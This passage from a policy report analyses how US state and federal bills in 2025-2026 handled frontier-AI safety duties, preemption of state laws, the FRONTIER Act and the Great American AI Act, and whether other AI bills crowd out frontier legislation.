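Sponsors replied that they were asking for information and leaving companies free to build their models as they liked. Fiefia told the Utah committee that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. In Tennessee, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project said the bill fell within the federal exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He also pointed out that state officials could accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. But Doris spoke in mid-April, after the Senate committee had removed the bill's frontier half, which made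 his claim much easier to defend.

NetChoice has the better argument about the exception, because a plan for keeping a model from helping to build a nerve agent protects children only as it protects everyone else. The sponsors are right that a duty to publish a plan is different from a rule about how to build a model, but that argument supports frontier-safety laws in general, with or without child protection. Since the order and the framework were not statutes, states willing to defy the White House could also have passed the frontier rules without relying on an exception.

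The exception gave legislators a reason to separate the two goals. Schultz could set HB 286 aside and still promise a chatbot bill, and Yager could drop the frontier rules and still offer senators a child-safety bill. The combined bills in Illinois and Nebraska called for a single plan covering both kinds of risk, which might have been harder to split by amendment. Legislators in each state abandoned the combined bill and passed another bill that addressed one of the goals.

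## Congress 2025 and 2026: online-safety and copyright bills traded for preemption

The child-safety exception that gave legislators a reason to split the combined bills came from a longer federal effort to override state AI laws. Republicans in Congress first tried to override them without offering a federal rule in return. By June 2026 the White House was offering a trade: Congress would block state AI laws for three years and pass online-safety and likeness bills that campaigners already wanted. That same month, two House members proposed a different trade, replacing the states' frontier-safety duties with federal ones.

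### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology. No state had yet enacted a frontier-safety law, so the moratorium would have made California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted later, unenforceable from the start.

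A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules limit these bills to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a milder version of the moratorium with Cruz. It would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, which has a large music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act a year earlier. The compromise did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections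 of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described Republicans "shopping" new language around Congress. One possible vehicle was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise sparing state laws that protect children or prevent fraud. But President Trump's opposition to frontier laws such as the RAISE Act seemed unlikely to fade. The article also reports that a political group planned to spend millions of dollars to defeat the act's author, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

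### The December order and the March recommendations

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order instead created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some of those states.

The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a national standard for Congress to enact, which would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limited what the advisers could recommend but did not formally stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, so sponsors who treated the exemption as protection from lawsuits were relying partly on the administration's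 goodwill.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the recommendations would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, make zoning decisions about AI infrastructure, and decide how their own police and schools use AI. But states could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

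Frontier-safety duties fall on developers, so none of these exemptions clearly protects those duties from preemption. The exemptions cover subjects over which states have long had authority, and many voters would notice if Congress took that authority away. The White House has a reasonable case for treating frontier risk differently, since a model that could help somebody make a nerve agent endangers people in every state. That case supports creating federal frontier duties, but it does not justify removing state duties without a replacement.

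### Three campaigns with a history before AI

The June 2026 offer involved two named bills and a federal age-verification requirement, and only one of the three was mainly about AI.

Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA) in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. A former Facebook employee had recently leaked the company's research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. KOSA would require online platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. Civil-liberties groups have long argued that platforms would respond by deleting lawful posts about subjects such as sexuality and mental health.

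The *NO FAKES Act* would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The underlying right dates back to at least 1953, when a federal appeals court recognised a "right of publicity" in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. Tennessee passed a publicity-rights law in 1984, after disputes over who could profit from Elvis Presley's name. Blackburn and three other senators published a draft of NO FAKES in October 2023, six months after an anonymous musician released a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd.

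Copyright protects a recording but not the sound of someone's voice, so NO FAKES is not strictly a copyright bill. But record companies were among its main supporters, and it borrows a remedy from the 1998 copyright law, which has platforms remove material after the owner complains. NO FAKES partly meets the tests for relabelling, because its goal and much of its coalition are old. However, a ban on realistic digital replicas would have had little use before the technology to make them existed.

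Congress passed laws in 1996 and 1998 to keep children away from online pornography, and both gave websites a reason to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court struck down the relevant parts of the first law in 1997, and courts kept the second from ever taking effect. The idea regained momentum in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. Neither the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) nor age verification depends on AI.

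### What Blackburn's package offered frontier safety

Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the White House was negotiating with key senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years and enact KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification. Stan also reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

In 2025, Blackburn refused to accept preemption until Congress had acted on children's safety, and the package would have met that condition. She acted much like a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's theory. She had spent years on two of the proposals, and the administration's wish for preemption gave her a chance to pass them. She had backed KOSA long before anyone offered her a trade, so nothing about this suggests that she was insincere.

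The exchange was very bad for frontier safety. None of the three measures would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a safety incident or publish a safety framework. KOSA's duty of care concerns minors who use online platforms, and NO FAKES concerns imitation. The three-year block would have suspended state frontier laws unless negotiators exempted them. Without an exemption, a package that became law in June 2026 would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 until mid-2029. It would also have delayed New York's duties, due in January 2027, and Illinois's first audits, due in January 2028. The first frontier bill, California's SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024, less than three years before the suspension would have begun.

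This trade would have been worse for frontier safety than dilution, which at least leaves a weakened provision in place. Supporters of two older agendas, online safety and copyright, would have received their laws, and frontier-safety provisions would have been among those preempted in return.

Free-speech groups objected to the package, according to Stan. They usually object to age verification because adults must also identify themselves, which makes anonymous reading harder. They also worry that a takedown system for digital replicas would remove parody and news along with fraud. These objections would apply even if the package left state AI laws alone. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not enacted a statute that broadly overrode state AI laws, so the trade had not happened.

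### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. The 269-page discussion draft had four other sponsors from both parties. It followed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

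The draft's duties for frontier developers resemble those in state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also protect employees who report violations of federal AI law, with double back pay for those who face retaliation.

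The draft goes further than the states on outside checks. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. Under the draft, a licensed *independent verification organization* (IVO) would also judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is the main thing missing from the Illinois audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

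In return, the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office distinguishes laws the draft would "federalize", including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, from laws it would preempt, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Roll Call points out that the draft makes no such distinction. Both kinds of state law would stop applying, but a similar federal duty would replace those that are "federalized".

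Federal duties would not always have matched the state versions. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, so a 15-day federal deadline would have given developers there an extra 12 days. But a Texas developer with no customers in those three states would have had frontier duties for the first time, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce those duties.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turns the current "floor" into "a federal ceiling". He has a point, since Illinois added a mandatory audit less than a year after California had left one out, and the draft would have stopped another state from making a similar improvement. But he was less persuasive about how strict the ceiling would be, because the draft's outside checks were stronger than any a state had enacted. Brendan Steinhauser of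 the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

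### An old cybersecurity law and other additions

The draft also covered subjects other than frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists material in it from several existing bipartisan bills, on subjects such as education, fraud and data-centre energy use. The draft included a study of government pressure on AI companies over content, prize competitions for forecasting job losses, and a Government Accountability Office review of liquid cooling.

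One addition to the draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to 2035. That law lets companies warn each other about cyber threats without risking an antitrust lawsuit. If hackers try to steal one laboratory's model weights, for example, the laboratory can describe the attack to its competitors. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

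Here supporters of the older agenda needed a bill to attach it to, the reverse of the usual pattern in the state cases. The renewal might have attracted members who cared more about hacking than about frontier models. It could also have brought the dispute over the cybersecurity agency into the frontier debate. Research on omnibus bills suggests that such additions are safest when party leaders choose them, but this draft came from six members, who were still asking for comments.

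Organised labour opposed the draft despite its additions for workers. The draft would have required employers to say in certain layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate the share of job losses AI caused. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists labour, civil-society and industry groups among the opponents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

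Trahan's office said that state labour, civil-rights and privacy laws would survive, as would rules on how people use AI. Opponents had some reason to doubt how clear the line was between these and rules on AI development. If a state required the developer of hiring software to test it for bias before selling it to employers, the developer and the state could disagree over whether this was a rule about development or employment, and the draft would have left a court to decide.

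### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four co-sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It drops the sections on education, workers, fraud and cybersecurity, leaving a frontier-safety bill with no older policy goals attached.

| | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
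| Who needs an IVO | The same companies | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders against a model | No | Yes |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically on AI development | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
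| Preemption expires | After three years | Never |

The change from revenue to spending fills part of a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that earns $40 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI over three years is too small for the main duties in California, New York or Illinois, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to have a framework and a yearly compliance audit. A laboratory with no sales would still have neither duty. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent $700 million on AI over three years would lose the framework duty it has now.

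The bill also requires developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, while Illinois requires them to report unauthorised access only if it leads to death or injury. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bill allows up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that withheld its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million.

The largest developers would need an IVO to assess them at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. No state law sets such a standard. The standard would be very hard to apply, and two competent assessors could disagree widely about the same model, because they would have to weigh something like faster drug discovery against a small and uncertain chance of an epidemic.

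After a bad assessment, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. The assessment would not automatically stop a release. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO or to submit these reports, but not for running an unacceptable risk. Later regulations would specify when a company must correct a problem.

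The bill gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without immunity, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful. The main substitute is the risk of losing the licence, which the government must revoke if an IVO approves models that turn out to be unacceptably risky or if it stops being independent of the industry.

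### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that has no equivalent in the three state laws.

Suppose an IVO finds that a new model gives novices reliable help in making a pathogen. If the IVO considers the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, without advance notice if there is no time. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

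The power could be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. Companies could object that many capable models fit that definition, especially since courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

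The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration has already used other laws to restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company might reasonably prefer the strong power in the bill, which comes with deadlines and hearings, to a vaguer one without them.

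### Which state rules would survive the FRONTIER Act

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The clause covers outside audits, incident reports, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

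If a state had enacted a combined bill such as Utah's HB 286, the FRONTIER Act would preempt its catastrophic-risk plan but probably not its child-protection plan. A similar federal duty would replace most of the state's frontier rules.

State whistleblower laws also seem to survive, because protecting employees is not one of the three subjects. That would preserve Connecticut's frontier-safety provision and part of California's SB 53. But employees in other states would lose the protection that the June draft offered. There is no public sign that the sponsors traded that protection for something else.

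The clause might not stop a state from passing a stricter kind of rule. For example, a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, as California's SB 1047 would have, is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer could still argue that such a law conflicts with the federal system, and a court might agree. If the court disagreed, Congress would have overridden the mild state rules but still allowed the ones that companies opposed most.

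The bill's timing could weaken protection. It gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but it does not delay the preemption clause. If the clause took effect at once, California could lose its power to enforce its own framework duty up to a year before the federal duty began. The clause applies to "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new, but the summary from Trahan's office makes that reading harder to defend.

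The second concerns the compute threshold, which is the same 10^26 operations that the states use. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. If a new training method produced dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. California's yearly review can recommend raising or lowering the state's threshold.

Narrower preemption won over at least one critic. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, had objected to the June draft's preemption but now backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules.

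In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, asked for a committee vote in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

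### The Senate draft and a postponed markup

In the Senate, Cruz worked on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms under discussion in September, based on a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

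A duty of care would revive the part of SB 1047 that California gave up after Governor Newsom's veto. It would be stronger than a duty to publish and follow a framework, since a company that followed a bad framework could still violate it. Its effect would depend on who tests the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them, and this was a main point of disagreement. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state duties the bill would override.

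Cruz had scheduled a *markup*, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out, because the committee's chair named another goal as his reason for putting off work on AI safety.

However, the delay does not explain why the bill failed to advance that autumn. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described concerns from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and a wider dispute about how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz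 blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said any markup would have to wait until after the November election. An earlier markup might have forced the senators to settle their differences, but it could also have exposed those differences sooner.

Cantwell then proposed her own frontier framework. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that such a framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. On the Great American AI Act, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI demanded nearly the opposite. A bill that satisfies one side on preemption will probably lose some support from the other, even if both accept its safety duties.

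### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic was also circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

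This would protect companies better than the FRONTIER Act would against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it would be slower in an emergency because the government would first have to persuade a judge. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, the effect on state frontier-safety duties is uncertain.

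### What each proposal would do to state frontier duties

| Proposal | Lost | Kept | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Frontier-specific duties, for ten years | General laws | None |
| Blackburn package, June 2026 | Probably all frontier duties, for three years | Unclear | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | States' own versions, for three years; 72-hour reports in New York and Illinois | Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, as federal duties | Outside checks on whether safeguards are adequate; daily fines; whistleblower protection in every state |
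| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States' own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry | The same kinds of duty under federal law; apparently state whistleblower protection | Reports of stolen weights; daily fines; six-monthly assessments of the largest developers; emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear, with no published text | Unclear | Duty of care; power to block a release |
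| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some state laws, with the wording under revision | Unclear | Power to block a model through a court |

The federal proposals that directly addressed frontier models offered more to frontier safety than the Blackburn package, which was built around older policy goals. But the package might have been easier to pass, since the White House was negotiating it and the Senate had already passed one of its bills with 91 votes.

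Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The annual defence bill is an obvious vehicle for a late attempt at preemption, as it was in 2025. If Congress does nothing, the New York and Illinois laws will start to apply in January 2027.

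## Do other AI bills use up the attention that frontier safety needs?

Senator Ted Cruz openly put child safety ahead of a committee vote on AI safety, but in most of the state cases there was much weaker evidence that other AI bills crowded out frontier safety. If crowding out is common, it might still be visible in data on how many AI bills of all kinds are filed, how many pass, and what happens to frontier bills as the others multiply.

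### How limited a legislature's attention is

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at once. A legislature partly gets around this limit by dividing its work among committees, which together can handle many subjects at the same time. But a disputed bill also needs the attention of party leaders and the full chamber, who have to take subjects more or less one at a time.

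State legislatures are short of time and expertise. Utah's annual session, for example, lasts 45 days. *Regulating AI* (2026) notes that state policymakers often lack the technical knowledge and resources to write AI rules.

Suppose a committee has time to hear 20 AI bills and picks them at random. A frontier bill has a 50% chance of a hearing if the committee receives 40 bills, but only a 20% chance if it receives 100, even if support for the bill stays the same. In practice, chairs choose deliberately, so a bill that legislative leaders want will probably still get a hearing, and the bills with the least support are the first to miss out.

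The number of hearings can also grow. If the chair in the example responds to the 100 bills by hearing 50 of them, the frontier bill's chance of a hearing is back to 50%. Similarly, more committees took an interest in nuclear power as it became prominent. Engine reports that Arizona was the first state to set up a House committee dedicated to AI and innovation. In Illinois, the many other AI bills may have helped SB 315 by giving senators a reason to set aside time for AI.

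Legislatures can expand committee time more easily than floor time or party leaders' time. Other AI bills are therefore most likely to crowd out frontier-safety bills late in a session, and when leaders have to negotiate bills personally.

### What states filed and enacted

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 144. Nearly half of the new laws (67) dealt with deepfakes. Another 27 contained no mandates, and 22 applied only to public bodies. The remaining 28 imposed duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and two of these were the frontier laws of California and New York.

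In *Patchwork or Consensus*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated developers or companies using AI. Ten of the 276 concerned chatbots.

Chatbots then became a much more common subject of bills. They were the main subject of about eight of the 210 bills (3.8%) that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the number for 2026 at nearly 126, in 37 states.

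| | 2025 | 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills filed | 1,208 | Over 1,500 | MultiState for 2025, Engine for 2026 |
| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 | Babwah Brennen |
| Laws with duties for private companies | 28 | No comparable count | MultiState |
| Chatbot bills filed | About 8 | Nearly 126 | Gluck and colleagues for 2025, Future of Privacy Forum for 2026 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 | 14 by July 1 | Babwah Brennen |
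| Frontier laws | 2 | Illinois's law and Connecticut's whistleblower provision | Babwah Brennen |

The July figures understate the year because California had not enacted any AI laws by then. It later enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas, according to Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

Frontier bills were rare in both 2025 and 2026. They made up 2.9% of the bills that Gluck and her colleagues tracked in 2025, or about six, although a separate "AI safety" category (5.4%) may include a few more. Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan listed six states with frontier bills. So frontier bills did not disappear when legislators began filing many chatbot bills, but there are too few to rule out a modest effect.

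### Why the trackers disagree

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) estimates that states enacted about 100 AI laws in 2025, as reported in Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025), while Babwah Brennen estimates 159.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and money for AI education. Gluck and her colleagues were looking for bills likely to affect companies, so they left out most bills on elections, housing and schools, as well as changes to criminal law, which excludes many deepfake bills.

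Bill counts also depend on when they were taken. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a March count by NCSL of just over 800 bills in the 2026 sessions, while Engine's figure of 1,500 comes from later in the year.

Duplicates inflate the number of AI bills. New York often has two versions of a bill, one in each chamber. MultiState counts such a pair as two bills when introduced but as one law if it passes, which makes the passage rate for AI bills look lower than it is. The research on shared text found that legislators also refile failed bills.

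Counts differ even for small categories of law. Babwah Brennen counted 14 states that enacted companion-chatbot "or similar" laws in the first half of 2026. Two months later, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found only 12 states with such laws, even counting California and New York, which had passed theirs in 2025. Sources also differ on which states have frontier laws. Engine describes Connecticut's SB 5 as regulating frontier developers, while AEI lists only California, New York and Illinois.

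Two counts of state legislation differ by more than definitions can easily explain. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, an early count from 2025, found 53 bills on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material and 33 on elections, and recorded none of them as signed into law. MultiState found 65 deepfake laws by November. Some of these passed after the Brookings count, but most legislatures finish by early summer, so the Brookings tracker probably missed many laws or was slow to update.

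### What a small share can and cannot show

Two of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted in 2025 (1.4%) were frontier laws. That share doesn't show that other AI bills crowded out frontier legislation, because it could be just as low without any crowding out.

If states had passed none of the 67 deepfake laws, and this had not affected frontier bills, there would have been 77 AI laws and the frontier share would have been 2/77, or 2.6%. That is nearly double the actual share, even though California and New York would have passed the same frontier laws.

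Suppose instead that the deepfake bills had taken up time that a third state needed for its frontier bill. Without them, there would have been 78 laws, three of them (3.8%) on frontier safety. Researchers would observe a share of 1.4% in both scenarios. To tell the scenarios apart, they would need to know whether the third state's bill would have passed without the deepfake bills, which they can't learn from counting bills.

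The rate at which frontier bills pass is a better measure of crowding out than their share of all AI bills. Two of roughly six frontier bills from 2025 became law, compared with 12% of all AI bills. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because the numbers are tiny, the two rates come from different trackers, and sponsors may file frontier bills only where they expect them to pass. Passage rates also don't account for provisions that legislators remove before a bill passes, such as the audit requirement in California's SB 53.

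The falling share of AI bills that become law is a weak sign that legislatures have limited capacity for them. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of AI bills that MultiState counted rose by 91%, from 634 to 1,208, while the number of laws rose by 45%, from 99 to 144. The share that passed fell from 15.6% to 11.9%. The number of laws would not have grown if legislatures had a fixed amount of time for AI, but it might have kept pace with the number of bills if time were no constraint. The share could also have fallen because the 2025 bills were worse, more controversial or more often duplicates. A rate of 12% is not unusual, since MultiState says that less than 15% of all state bills normally become law.

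Filing a bill takes little of anyone's attention. Constantin (2026), in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, describes a period of about ten days in July when members of Congress introduced AI bills on childhood cancer, tax fraud, border surveillance, chatbots and data centres. She thought almost none were likely to pass. Bills like these can make a legislature look busy without taking any hearings away from a frontier bill.

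### Which states legislate, and which bills fail

Two studies published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, compare all 50 states using *qualitative comparative analysis*. This method classifies each state by a few conditions, such as high income or a Democratic governor, and searches for combinations shared by states with the same outcome. It can find more than one combination for the same outcome, but it does not estimate how much each condition matters.

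*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses 385 bills to study which states are most active on AI. The most active were mainly Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and high-income states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states introduced less AI legislation, as did states with older populations that were also poorer or had a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to legislate on AI, while others do not want to.

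California, New York and Illinois, the three states with full frontier laws, belong to both of the active groups. They are also among the top four states in MultiState's count of major AI actions to date, which lists 38 for California, 16 for Texas, and 15 each for New York and Illinois. If other AI bills usually displaced frontier bills, we might expect to see frontier laws in less active states. But states with large staffs and sympathetic majorities can produce more AI laws of every kind, which could hide some displacement of frontier bills within each state.

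The other study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question. It recorded whether each of 386 bills had passed, failed or was still active on October 20, 2025. Bills on "responsible governance" passed most often, with 44 of 114 (38.6%) enacted. Only 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust had passed, and the share was even lower for bills to protect individuals. Richer states had more failed bills and a higher failure rate, which Denford and his co-authors attribute to several causes, including "legislative congestion".

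This is probably the closest published evidence for a general crowding-out effect, but the article does not measure congestion. It has no data on hearings, committee workloads or floor time, so congestion is an interpretation of the link between state income and bill failure. Richer states may also have stronger industry lobbies, a possibility raised elsewhere in the article, and this could also explain the link.

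Some of the differences between states may also reflect the date of the count, because legislative calendars vary. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, most states' sessions last two years and began in 2025. In those states, a bill that had not passed by October could usually still pass, but in Texas, where the legislature meets every other year, it had already failed.

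The six conditions in the passage study can combine in 64 ways, more than the number of states, so many combinations have one example or none. Neither study reports frontier bills separately, so both could miss a real effect of congestion on those bills.

### Bills that only order a study

Many AI bills would not regulate anything. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills for AI keywords and checked their method against NCSL's database. They found 3,124 AI bills, used a language model to sort them, and had people validate the results. Of these bills, 61.7% were regulatory, one in four only created a task force, study or report, and the rest, about one in eight, promoted AI.

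If that proportion held in 2025, about 300 of MultiState's 1,208 bills would have been procedural. Such bills are usually short and uncontroversial, so each should take less time than the average AI bill.

But a study can also replace a rule. Tennessee's legislators turned two chatbot bills into studies in 2026, and the same could happen to a frontier bill. Yet a study can give legislators expertise they lack. The advice that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047 helped produce SB 53. *Regulating AI* found that 31 states had set up AI committees of some kind and that 18 of these had published reports. To learn whether these committees help or delay frontier laws, researchers would have to follow what each state did next.

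Langehennig and Roney's keyword search could miss laws relevant to relabelled agendas, such as Idaho's 2019 law on risk scores, which never mentions artificial intelligence, and Arizona's insurance law, from which legislators removed the references to AI. It could also include a budget bill that mentions AI once. Their classification describes what a bill would do and doesn't measure how long legislators spent on it.

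### Does worry about one AI risk reduce worry about another?

Critics of AI-safety campaigns have often argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them.

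Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

The opposite danger for frontier safety is that attention to chatbots or discrimination might reduce concern about catastrophe. The main finding makes a simple trade-off between the two worries less plausible, but it does not settle the question. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while a real campaign can last for years.

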